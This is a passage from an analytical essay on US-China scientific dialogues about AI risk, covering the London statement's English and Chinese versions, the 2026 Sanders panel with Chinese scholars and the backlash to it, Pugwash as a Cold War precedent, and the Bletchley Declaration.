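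The scientists also did not mention their own red lines. In Beijing they had wanted to rule out any system that could autonomously carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks. The systems they described in London come close to that line and may have crossed it, depending on how much human direction they need. The scientists now proposed controlling who may use such systems instead of forbidding them. That is probably more realistic once the systems exist, but it gives whoever approves the users a good deal of power. The scientists asked for privacy safeguards when developers monitor users, which the Beijing proposal for registration did not include. They did not say what should happen if a government approved only users it found politically reliable.

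### The London text in two languages

Tsinghua AIR published the statement in Chinese and English on the same page. It calls the English version the original and the Chinese version the official translation. The two differ in several places.

| Subject | English | Chinese, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state actors | Individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI | Actors without government authorization, either organized groups or individuals |
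| What states should commit to | "Prevention efforts" | Working together to prevent the threats |
| Damage from cyberattacks, early in the text | Some is "now likely" | Some is now hard to avoid |
| Damage in the coming year, at the end | Significant damage is "likely" | Significant damage is possible |
| What is at stake | Trillions of dollars and millions of lives | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |
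| National capacity to test models | "Domestic" | 自主, "independent" or "self-reliant" |

The English and Chinese versions differ most in substance in how they define a non-state actor. If a government hires a private company to break into a foreign power grid, the English definition could cover the company because it is a non-governmental entity, but the Chinese definition does not because the company has government authorization. The opposite is true of an official who steals an AI tool and uses it for personal gain, since he belongs to a government but lacks authorization. The first case matters more because governments can use private hackers to hide their own part in an attack. The Chinese wording would leave such hackers out of a text that already contains little about states.

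That could be a political choice or a translator's attempt to define an unfamiliar term. "Without government authorization" is a natural way to explain "non-state" to a Chinese reader, and it makes clearer than the English does that what matters is who is behind an attack.

The other differences do not point in one direction. The Chinese text is firmer about joint action, although the English also calls for coordination elsewhere in the text. The Chinese is more alarming about cyber damage at the start and less alarming at the end. It gives a smaller sum of money at stake but a larger number of lives. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so translators often make errors of a factor of ten, and someone may have done so twice here. "Self-reliant" echoes Beijing's policy of depending less on foreign technology, but it is also an ordinary way to say that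 a country can do something by itself.

All of this relies on Tsinghua's copies. If the organizers' versions, which are the definitive ones, match each other, the differences are the university's editing errors and not evidence of what the signatories agreed to. The earlier Oxford statement had similar mismatches on the dialogues' own website, so careless translation is at least as likely an explanation as political editing. Careless translation would still be a problem, because the group is asking two rival governments to agree on exact thresholds.

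### How each side announced it

Tsinghua AIR posted its article on May 27, more than five weeks after the meeting. After Venice, Tsinghua had taken only ten days to post. Five weeks is a long delay for a warning about the coming year, although the organizers may have published the text earlier. Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, posted in English on June 3 and linked to the declaration on the organizers' website.

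As after Venice, each institute put its own scientist first. AIR's article opens with Zhang, and the IIIS article's list of participants opens with Yao. The IIIS article calls the text the "IDAIS London Declaration". Governments often use the word "declaration" for texts they adopt at summits, but the article later explains that this one is a consensus statement by scientists and governance experts. It also reports that Fynn Heide, the Safe AI Forum's chief executive, had led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua in March, a month before the London meeting. The organizers evidently kept up their Chinese relationships between dialogues, even when the next one was in Europe.

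Both institutes summarized the milder recommendations, such as protecting infrastructure and improving tests, but left out the legal compact, the delayed releases and the special responsibility of the United States and China. AIR's readers could find all three in the full text below the summary, in either language, whereas Huanqiu gave its readers much less after the Shanghai meeting.

A handful of searches found no Western press coverage of the London statement, though they could easily have missed some. If coverage was that thin, the Western signatories ran little risk of criticism at home, because hardly anyone there would have heard about the statement. Thin coverage would also have left a Chinese state university as one of the main sources on the statement, and the university made its own translation and chose which demands to include in its summary.

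## The Capitol Hill panel of April 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont hosted a public discussion at the US Capitol on April 29, 2026, ten days after the London dialogue ended. The panel included Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who had both signed earlier statements, along with Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The panelists did not sign a text, but Chinese and Western scientists gave a public warning together, as they had in the joint statements. This time American politicians noticed, and their reaction shows that such an appearance can be politically damaging in the United States.

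The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and was streamed live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Xue and Zeng joined online from China, where it was 7 a.m. the next day. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that the audience in the room was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists.

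### What Xue and Zeng said

All four panelists thought Geoffrey Hinton was not exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Zeng said that he, Xue and Tegmark had signed a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every task. He said nobody yet had the scientific evidence or a practical method to keep such a system safe.

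He also doubted that anyone could ever prove an AI system completely safe, citing Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's results on the limits of mathematics. The argument is loose, because those results do not rule out proofs about particular programs. It is also hard to reconcile with the Beijing statement, which Zeng had signed and which listed mathematical proof as one way to show safety.

Xue said that international efforts to manage AI were "fragmented" because the risks are uncertain, the technology moves faster than the rules, and rivalry divides the leading countries. He called the idea of a US-China AI race inaccurate and wanted "safe zones" where scientists from both countries could work on safety standards and technology. These remarks come from a transcript in the Pekingnology newsletter article *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

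Sanders asked Xue what China was doing about the risks. Xue described a system of laws, quickly updated regulations and voluntary company commitments, which he said still had "weaknesses and problems here and there". He cited China's rules for generative AI but did not mention that regulators use such rules to keep out politically sensitive content. The exchange was probably the closest the panel came to giving the Chinese government unearned standing, because an American senator had given Xue a platform for a favorable and incomplete account of how China governs AI.

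Hardly any of the critics complained about that answer, because most of them had attacked the event before it began, objecting to the guest list. Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, criticized Sanders himself. In remarks quoted by the liberal blog Crooks and Liars in *House Intelligence Chair Calls Bernie Sanders A 'Threat To National Security'* (2026), he brought up Sanders's Cold War visit to the Soviet Union, said the senator "embraces Chinese communism" and called him a threat to national security.

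### Whether they spoke for the Chinese state

Conservative outlets presented the two scientists as agents of their government. Fox News called them "Chinese Ministry of Science-linked officials". The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* described them as "CCP-backed academics" and said that Tsinghua does research for China's military. Stoll's Daily Wire article, *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, called them Sanders's "Chinese allies".

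Michael Sobolik, a China expert at the conservative Hudson Institute, was more measured. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but found them overstated. He objected to partnering "with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them. That objection assumes that inviting Xue and Zeng amounts to inviting the Party.

Xue and Zeng do have state ties. Both sit on the science ministry's AI governance committee, although neither is an official. Friendlier reports included less about these ties. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) and Responsible Statecraft identified Xue only as a Tsinghua professor, though Broadband Breakfast mentioned the committee. Sanders introduced both guests only by their employers. Xue referred in passing to "the committee" on which he and Zeng had worked, but few American viewers would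 have known what it was.

Zeng made things worse by saying that the world needs scientists to keep "a very independent role" and that all four speakers came from science and science policy. Someone who advises a ministry can have independent views, but he should tell the audience that he advises it when he makes that argument. Sanders could have given a fuller introduction by adding one sentence, which would have left Fox News with less to reveal.

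Xue's remarks fit the charge better than Zeng's. A Chinese official could have given Xue's account of Chinese regulation, though perhaps without admitting weaknesses. An official seems less likely to call for a stop to superintelligence, as Zeng did, because Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as governable.

### Whether foreigners should shape American rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different argument in a post before the event. He accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and compared this to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president. He said the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". This argument would apply even if Xue and Zeng were entirely independent of Beijing, since they would still be foreign.

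Neither of them proposed an American law. Sanders mostly asked them about Chinese policy, international cooperation and the dangers of AI. Tegmark made the bluntest criticism of American regulation, saying that the United States regulates AI less than sandwiches.

Bessent was more accurate about global standards, because Xue did want scientists from both countries to develop them together. The Washington Post's editorial board, one of the few critics to respond to the discussion itself, also objected to shared rules. In an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous," which Pekingnology quotes, the board said the two Chinese academics had argued for involving the United Nations. In the transcript of their remarks, Xue mentions UN bodies mainly as examples of efforts that are not working well enough.

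The underlying disagreement is about who should write the standards. Excluding China does little harm if American companies stay ahead and behave responsibly. But if dangerous models come from both countries, Chinese developers need to accept the standards too, and they are more likely to do so if Chinese scientists helped write them.

### The charge about data centers

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed an immediate federal ban on building new AI data centers until Congress passed broader regulation. Several critics therefore saw the panel as part of a Chinese effort to slow American AI.

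The Free Beacon collected stories from China Daily, the Global Times and the state broadcaster CGTN about data centers driving up American electricity bills, and pointed out that China covers up to half the energy costs of its own companies' data centers. This is decent evidence of hypocrisy in Chinese state media. But the article connects the stories to the panel only through Sanders, who supported a moratorium and had invited two Chinese academics.

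Michael Rosen, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, went further in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). He wrote that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against data centers through Sanders. He gave no evidence that anyone in Beijing had influenced the senator, whose bill came out a month before the panel. Neither Xue nor Zeng mentioned data centers in their transcribed remarks.

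In May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, published a longer version of the accusation, written by Sam Lyman, a former adviser and speechwriter to Bessent. Domino Theory, a news site, found that he had drawn on the same state media output as the Free Beacon. The site also cited Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy, who thought Chinese outlets were probably exploiting complaints Americans already had. Ryan Fedasiuk, a colleague of Rosen's at the American Enterprise Institute, doubted that it was good politics to tell millions of Americans that the Party had paid for their opinions.

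A weaker version of the charge is true. Sanders's office had said the moratorium was meant to slow AI development, and a panel of scientists who called AI an existential threat helped him make that case. But Tegmark and Krueger could have helped him without any Chinese guests, who mainly gave opponents a way to attack the bill.

### Sanders's reply and the official talks

Sanders answered his critics a few hours before the panel. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that he told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. The comparison is a good reply to people who oppose all contact, but a president has the authority to bargain with a rival and can get something in return. A senator's guests cannot concede anything for the United States or obtain anything from China.

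On May 11, days before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Sanders welcomed the news that the two leaders would discuss AI risks, citing the panel's warnings as his reason (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). He asked Trump and Xi to let top scientists develop red lines and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. The panel probably didn't put AI safety on the agenda, since Sanders had said at the event itself that he was "surprised and delighted" to see it there.

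Trump and Xi agreed to start intergovernmental talks on AI. In July, Reuters reported that the first round would take place in September and that Bessent, the panel's most senior critic, would lead the American side in discussing AI risks with Chinese officials (relayed in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

Some critics rejected cooperation altogether. In a Wall Street Journal column reprinted in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), Jack Butler argued that Americans should not collaborate with China on AI, because the Soviet Union had often broken its agreements and China was no more reliable. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania called the panel "crazy" in a Fox interview, citing Chinese theft and espionage. Both objections apply at least as strongly to talks between governments, where each side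 has more secrets to lose.

Bessent's position was more consistent than it looks, because he was willing to talk to Chinese officials provided that the United States set the standard. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported him saying during the May summit that the two countries would not be talking if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

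It may be difficult to keep to that. By November the two governments planned to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xue, Sanders's guest, had suggested something similar at the panel, proposing "protocols for emergencies", according to Tsinghua's transcript. Nothing suggests that officials got the idea from him, but Bessent ended up close to the kind of cooperation Xue had recommended.

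The official talks do not rebut the charge that Xue and Zeng speak for the state. Everyone at an intergovernmental meeting knows whom the officials represent, but an audience may take a professor for an independent expert. The talks also have no bearing on data centers. Sanders could fairly say that his opponents had accepted the need to discuss AI safety with China, but not that they had been wrong about everything else.

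### Tsinghua's "joint warning"

A week after the panel, I-AIIG, the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads, published its own account, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The account says the scholars "issued a joint warning", which makes the event sound like another signed statement, whereas American reporters described a discussion.

"Joint warning" is a fair loose description, since all four speakers agreed that the danger was serious. But they had no agreed text, and Zeng "respectfully" disagreed with Krueger about the future because he thought superintelligence could be altruistic. Tsinghua's article omits this disagreement and all of the criticism in Washington. It also doesn't mention that Xue and Zeng took part online, so a reader would assume they were in the Capitol. Domino Theory wrongly reported that both men were on stage with Sanders.

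Tsinghua's summary makes Xue's proposals more specific than they were, saying he suggested mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risks. Neither idea appears in the Pekingnology transcript or in Tsinghua I-AIIG's own transcript, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published a week later. The institute's transcript includes Xue's admission that Chinese regulation has weaknesses but omits his answer about protecting children online, in which he praised rules meant to ensure that information is "accurate" and "true", words that can easily cover censorship.

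Party-state media may have ignored the event, but the only evidence is that three searches in Chinese and one in English found no coverage by them. If the government wanted to use the panel for propaganda, it passed up an easy story about an American senator asking Chinese experts for advice. The only Chinese publicity found came from Xue's own institute.

### Why the signed statements drew less fire

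Xue had signed much more demanding proposals than anything he said to Sanders. At the dialogues he had called for international auditors and mandatory testing, and in 2024 he co-wrote a paper in Science on extreme AI risks with Hinton, Bengio and Yao. Yet the Financial Times and Silicon UK reported the Beijing statement as AI news and did not suggest that the Western signatories had been disloyal. Other outlets may have attacked the statements, but any such attacks were much less prominent than those on Sanders.

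The articles criticizing the panel support this. Fox News, the Free Beacon and the Daily Wire looked for damaging facts about Xue and Zeng and listed their committee posts, university ties and work for UNESCO. None mentioned the dialogues, although a statement signed in Beijing alongside a former Chinese vice foreign minister would have helped their case. The writers either did not know about the statements or did not expect readers to care.

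Sanders is probably the main reason for the difference. He is a nationally known socialist with a bill that the AI industry opposes, and conservative outlets have attacked him for decades, while few of their readers have heard of Stuart Russell. The venue mattered too, because Chinese experts speaking to a senator in the Capitol look much more like foreign influence on American law than the same experts speaking to professors in Venice. Sanders also announced the event in advance, which gave opponents several days to object, whereas the dialogues' organizers publish their statements after the participants have gone home.

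The panel was also a better target because it took place shortly before a Trump-Xi summit and a month after the data center bill. The London statement, which scientists signed that same April, might have provided a test, but it is unclear whether it came out before the panel.

Most of the criticism fell on Sanders rather than on the Western scientists who appeared with him. Critics hardly mentioned Krueger, and Tegmark was back on Capitol Hill in September for a private, bipartisan briefing that Sanders arranged for senators. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* named Tegmark, Hinton and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as speakers, but nobody from China. Sanders may have left out Chinese scientists to spare Republican senators the same attacks, or because he had only an hour to fill. He still wanted cooperation with Beijing. Common Dreams' *Sanders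 Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported that he was urging Trump that same week to negotiate a "comprehensive" AI treaty with Xi.

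## The Cold War precedent: the Pugwash conferences

American politicians accused scientists of helping communist governments long before Sanders's panel. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee said that Soviet propagandists were using the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from the Soviet bloc and the West discussed nuclear weapons. Historians have since read many of the Soviet records, so they can check how much of the accusation was true.

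### The first meetings

*Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a collection of historical essays, traces the conferences to a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented in London in July 1955. Albert Einstein and nine other scientists had also signed it. The signatories warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the whole human race, and they called on scientists to "assemble in conference".

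None of the signatories was Soviet. Russell had sent a draft to Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist, whose reply the Communist Party's leaders had approved. Skobeltsyn was cautiously positive but wanted to meet and edit the text first, and Russell published it without his changes. The scientists in the AI dialogues have avoided this problem by agreeing on their text at the meeting.

In July 1957, 22 scientists met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had an estate. More conferences followed, usually one or two a year, and by 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one. A small committee of scientists, at first mostly from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, decided whom to invite. Participants were not allowed to reveal who had said what, which made it easier to speak frankly.

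### How Moscow chose its delegates

The Soviet Communist Party's leaders approved the country's four-person delegation to the first conference. Its leader, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, had belonged to the party since 1932 and was vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Vladimir Pavlichenko came as a translator and monitored the meeting for the KGB. Before the second conference, in Quebec in 1958, the delegation received twelve pages of directives. The scientists were to press for a ban on nuclear tests and to use the recent launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, to stress the danger of nuclear war.

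The party was still vetting such delegations two decades later. In December 1980 its Secretariat told the Soviet academy to submit for approval the names and instructions of its delegates to separate arms control talks with American scientists. The secret resolution is in Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016).

This control also made the delegates useful. Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist who took part in Pugwash, thought the Soviet scientists always represented their government's positions, but he valued them as a direct route to Soviet policymakers. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". Soviet scientists could reach the people in charge even though they could not dissent openly, while Western scientists, who were free to criticize their governments, often had trouble getting officials to listen.

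Fabian Lüscher gives a good example in his essay on the Soviet participants, published in Kraft and Sachse's collection. In Quebec, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a small group of American and Soviet scientists hold unofficial talks on disarmament. Topchiev took the idea home, won the support of the scientific head of the Soviet atomic program, and wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The party's leadership approved the idea in June 1958, about two months after the conference, which was faster than Szilard could reasonably have expected from the White House. However, the talks did not take place that year.

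### The charge of propaganda

*Pugwash conferences* (1961), a staff report of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, concluded that the conferences were part of a Soviet plan to discredit American nuclear policy and win support for Moscow's. It said that some of the founders had supported communist causes and that the Soviet Academy of Sciences, under party discipline, had chosen the Soviet delegates. These delegates had far more political experience than the Americans, who attended only as individuals. The Federation of American Scientists printed the report's fifteen conclusions in a newsletter without comment.

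They also complained that the conferences had opened doors to delegations from communist countries that the United States did not recognize. This is a clear example of how such meetings can do harm by giving participants legitimacy.

The staff were right about how Moscow chose its delegates, though they understated its control, since the party's own leaders approved the list. They were also right that Moscow wanted to use the conferences for propaganda. Soon after the first one, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the party's Central Committee that it should take advantage of scientists' growing opposition to nuclear tests. On August 2, 1957, the committee ordered extensive press coverage of Pugwash and a large conference of Soviet scientists.

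Both orders had quick results. Within two weeks, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement that praised the Pugwash meeting and backed their government's proposal to suspend nuclear tests without inspections. Pravda and Izvestiia published articles by Topchiev and Skobeltsyn on August 16. In September more than 2,000 people gathered in Moscow, where the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov said he was happy that the government shared the scientists' view. Topchiev had meanwhile told the Soviet academy about fierce political arguments with the Americans in Pugwash that the press statements had left out.

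The staff's claim that the conferences tended to weaken American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression is much less convincing. Those arguments suggest that the Americans resisted well enough. By the early 1960s Western participants also included people close to their governments, such as Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, and Kissinger seems unlikely to have given in to Soviet pressure. The staff also conceded that their criticism of attempts to enforce unanimity might not apply to the December 1960 conference in Moscow, the latest at the time.

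Searches found no point-by-point reply from the participants. Their general answer was that Pugwash was politically neutral, which they tried to show by inviting Western scientists from both the left and the right, including some with ties to the political establishment. This reasonably answered the claim that the Western participants were communist sympathizers, but it did not address how Soviet newspapers used their names.

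### Eaton's money and Washington's distance

Eaton made the conferences easier to attack. He was a friend of Khrushchev and publicly called for cooperation with the Soviet Union. In 1960 he went to Moscow immediately after Khrushchev canceled a meeting with President Eisenhower over an American U-2 spy flight. The Soviet Union gave him its Lenin Peace Prize that year. According to a Soviet translator's memoirs, Soviet leaders did not take Eaton's offers to mediate very seriously but liked the propaganda value of his goodwill.

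The Pugwash Continuing Committee (1959) still acknowledged Eaton's financial support in a letter that March, although it had already begun to look for other funding. It later said, in a statement that FAS printed, that most of the money for its 1958 conference in Austria came from other donors. It accepted only secretarial help from Eaton for the 1959 conference and declined even that for the Moscow conference. The committee was worried about appearing "in the wrong light".

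The change did not satisfy the Senate staff, who made Eaton's money one of their fifteen points the following year. Other donors were hard to find, because suspicion of the American participants led some funders to prefer less controversial causes. The AI dialogues have a different weakness. Their funding is Western, so a critic in Beijing would have more reason than one in Washington to call it partisan.

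Suspicion continued after Eaton's role had shrunk. In 1964 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a second staff analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*, on Soviet attempts to influence the conferences. Lyndon Johnson's administration, by then in office, therefore had reason to fear attacks for dealing with Pugwash. The American scientists lost only part of their influence at home, because officials in Washington and London, according to Kraft and Sachse, had begun to see the conferences as a useful channel in the early 1960s, though they remained suspicious.

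### What historians credit to Pugwash

Admirers often credit Pugwash with helping to bring about three nuclear treaties: the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles. Writing in Noema, Nathan Gardels, whose institute hosted the Venice dialogue, adds the conventions on chemical and biological weapons to this list but gives no evidence for any of them.

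Historians describe the influence of the Pugwash conferences more cautiously. Kraft and Sachse cite Kai-Henrik Barth, who wrote that the conferences produced ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially around the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bernd Kubbig, who studied the missile defense treaty, called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers", which suggests that they made it easier for others to reach an agreement, a smaller achievement than writing a treaty or persuading a government to sign it.

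The test ban shows how hard it is to separate Pugwash's influence from other causes. Scientists had discussed a ban at Pugwash from the start, but the Soviet government had its own reasons to want one. The main dispute was over inspections on Soviet territory, which governments avoided by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. They signed it only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. There were also other unofficial channels besides Pugwash. The American journalist Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months before the treaty.

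The evidence is thin partly because Pugwash's leaders preferred conversation to written records, and governments kept many nuclear records secret. Kraft and Sachse therefore suggest that historians worry less about influence in the narrow sense, and they cite the organization's long life as a sign of its usefulness. That is weak evidence, because an organization can survive for decades if its participants and donors like it. Missing records may explain why nobody has proved that Pugwash changed a treaty, but they don't justify assuming that it did.

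Pugwash and its longtime secretary general, Joseph Rotblat, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics". The prize does not show that those efforts caused any treaty.

There is good evidence that Pugwash gave scientists a way to pass ideas between hostile governments, as in Szilard's case. Some of these ideas plausibly made arms control easier to negotiate, but the evidence falls well short of showing that any of the three treaties would have failed without the conferences.

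### The suspension over Sakharov

In 1980 American scientists withdrew contact instead. The US National Academy of Sciences had run exchanges with the Soviet academy since 1959. Khronika tekushchikh sobytii's *The Exile of Sakharov* (1980) records that police in Moscow stopped a car carrying Andrei Sakharov on January 22, 1980. Sakharov, a physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and become a leading dissident, had just condemned the invasion of Afghanistan. The authorities exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners.

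Sakharov was a foreign associate of the American academy, and its president, Philip Handler, called the exile "an act of deliberate bad will", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow*. The academy's council then voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint seminars, workshops and new projects for six months. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reported the vote and said that some of the three dissenters probably wanted tougher measures. The first event affected was a laser conference in Arizona that 15 Soviet scientists were due to attend. Individual visits could continue, because the council considered them a matter of conscience.

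The academy also exempted arms control. It set up a committee on the subject in May and proposed talks to the Soviet academy in June, only four months after the suspension began. The party wanted to approve the Soviet delegates to those talks. The exemption made sense to anyone who feared nuclear war, but it lightened the penalty, because Moscow gained a new channel for discussing nuclear weapons even as it lost seminars on physics and psychology.

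The academy extended the suspension until 1985 and then ended it while Sakharov was still in exile. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the American academies' own history, explains that the council had lost too much contact with the Soviet academy to hope for its help in human rights cases. Sakharov returned to Moscow in December 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

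Sakharov did think foreign scientists had helped him. In the memoirs excerpted in Time's *Sakharov*, he wrote that the intervention of Handler and others "might have forestalled further steps against me". But he was referring to protests in the first two weeks of his exile, apparently before the council voted. Scientists can protest publicly without ending seminars, so his remark is better evidence for speaking out than for cutting ties.

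At a 1988 press conference with his American counterpart, the Soviet academy's president admitted that his country's human rights record was unsatisfactory. The academies' history gives some credit for this to the American academy's stand on human rights. The admission came three years after the exchanges had resumed, so it could also be an argument for contact, though Gorbachev's reforms probably mattered more than either the stand or the exchanges.

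The academy's action is also hard to separate from the other events of 1980. The US government had already postponed high-level exchanges because of Afghanistan, as Physics Today reported that March, but a separate environmental agreement between the two governments survived. *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (Doel, 2025) describes a group of American climate researchers who disagreed about whether to attend a symposium in Siberia that summer, and four of them went. Many American participants remember the 1980s as a golden age of joint research.

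Whether the suspension achieved anything therefore depends on its purpose. It did little or nothing to change how the Soviet government treated Sakharov. But the academy did stop putting its name on most joint events with an institution whose government had exiled one of the academy's associates. Someone who objects to legitimizing a government may consider that worthwhile in itself.

### How far the comparison holds

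The AI dialogues most resemble Pugwash in the unequal position of the two sides. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, has the kind of access that made Topchiev useful, and he too cannot freely criticize his government. According to Kraft and Sachse, China's government chose politically reliable scientists for the Pugwash conferences, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards.

No evidence has emerged that the Chinese scientists in the AI dialogues have orders to promote their government's position, as the Soviet delegates did. That is only mildly reassuring, because historians could not read the Soviet directives until decades later. The Chinese signatories have also publicly asked for mandatory testing and international audits that Beijing has not adopted, which is better evidence that they are under looser control.

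This difference may also explain why the Soviet press publicized Pugwash much more than Chinese party-state media have publicized the dialogues. The Soviet government already wanted a test ban and could present the scientists as agreeing with it, whereas the Chinese government has less use for a statement that calls on it to do more. If so, a joint statement is most useful as propaganda when it calls for something the government already supports, and critics should consider what it calls for as well as who signed it.

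The AI dialogues are more public than Pugwash was. Pugwash issued some statements, such as a 1958 declaration on the dangers of war and the duties of scientists, but most of its work was confidential. The Senate staff complained of a "veil of secrecy". The AI scientists publish a text and a list of names after each meeting, which protects them from that complaint but gives both governments something to quote. Outsiders know little about the scientists' private sessions with officials, which are much closer to the Pugwash model.

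The comparison is weakest on commercial interests. Governments built nuclear weapons, so the Pugwash scientists mainly had to persuade governments. Companies build most advanced AI, and some of their executives and researchers have signed the dialogues' statements. Their companies could adopt a safety measure without waiting for a treaty, but they stand to lose money if a strict rule delays their products. Pugwash was not entirely free of such interests. Under the 1958 directives, the Soviet delegates were to say that civilian nuclear installations posed no danger, which protected an industry their government wanted to expand.

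Technical secrets may also be a bigger problem for AI. The National Research Council recounts that in 1982 a panel of the American academy examined how military technology was reaching the Soviet Union. The panel found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for an insignificant part of the leakage, though some Soviet visitors had come with instructions to gather information. Those visitors often spent months in American laboratories, whereas the AI dialogues last a few days. But a company researcher may know unpublished methods that would be valuable to a competitor. Guest and colleagues suggested that organizers keep the discussion conceptual and forbid participants to share technical specifics. That would reduce the risk, but it would make it harder to work out the tests and verification methods that the scientists want governments to adopt.

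## Texts signed or hosted by governments

The scientists who met at Ditchley Park released their statement on October 31, 2023. The next day, government delegations at Bletchley Park adopted a declaration on many of the same risks. The two texts are close enough in date and subject that comparing them shows how a statement by governments differs from one by scientists.

### The Bletchley Declaration

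*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as the UK government published it, ends with a list of "countries represented" and has no signatures. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, represented China, but no individual's name appears on the declaration. Most news reports said that governments had signed it, while the UK government wrote in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that countries had "agreed to" it. The difference hardly matters in practice because the declaration is not a treaty either way. New Zealand, which was not on the original list, joined in October 2024.

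There seems to be no public record of the negotiation, so outsiders cannot tell which delegation asked for which words. The text leaves governments a lot of discretion. It qualifies what they might do with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and twice allows for different "national circumstances". China would have wanted that discretion, but so would the United States and India.

The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They said developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous abilities. The governments also resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop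 their own policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024.

This text is much weaker than the Oxford statement. The governments did not propose mandatory registration, independent audits or red lines, and they did not say that AI might threaten humanity's existence. They also left out military uses, surveillance and censorship.

The government texts mention human rights, which the scientists' statements from Beijing and Venice do not. China gave up little by accepting the phrase, since it comes with no specific measure and governments often accept such language without living up to it. Still, China's acceptance makes it less likely that Chinese participants would have refused any mention of human rights at the scientists' meetings. The narrow agenda of those meetings better explains the omission, although a professor may have to be more careful with the phrase than a vice minister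 whose government has approved it.

### The objections to inviting China

Some British politicians did not want China at Bletchley. Liz Truss, who had been prime minister the year before, publicly urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. The government had also reportedly considered keeping Chinese delegates out of half the sessions for fear of spying.

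Sunak's government decided to include China only partially. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, called China's presence important but said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not be appropriate for it. China joined the general declaration but not the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a more practical statement that followed on the second day. *Safety Testing* lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies, none of them Chinese, as having discussed how governments and developers should work together on testing.

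This addresses the fear of spying better than it addresses Truss's objection, because Beijing's public standing came from the declaration. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, later judged the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct", on the grounds that preventing catastrophic harm requires China's involvement. That is a good reason to invite China, but it doesn't show that China's government had earned everything it gained.

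### How Chinese media used the declaration

Party-state media publicized Bletchley at once. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), published on the summit's second day, quoted Chinese experts who presented China's way of governing AI as an example for other countries, especially developing ones. One of them, the legal scholar Li Zonghui, said China's approach left more room for innovation than the European Union's. The governments at Bletchley had accepted that approaches "may differ", which is easy to present as approval, but they had not endorsed any country's approach.

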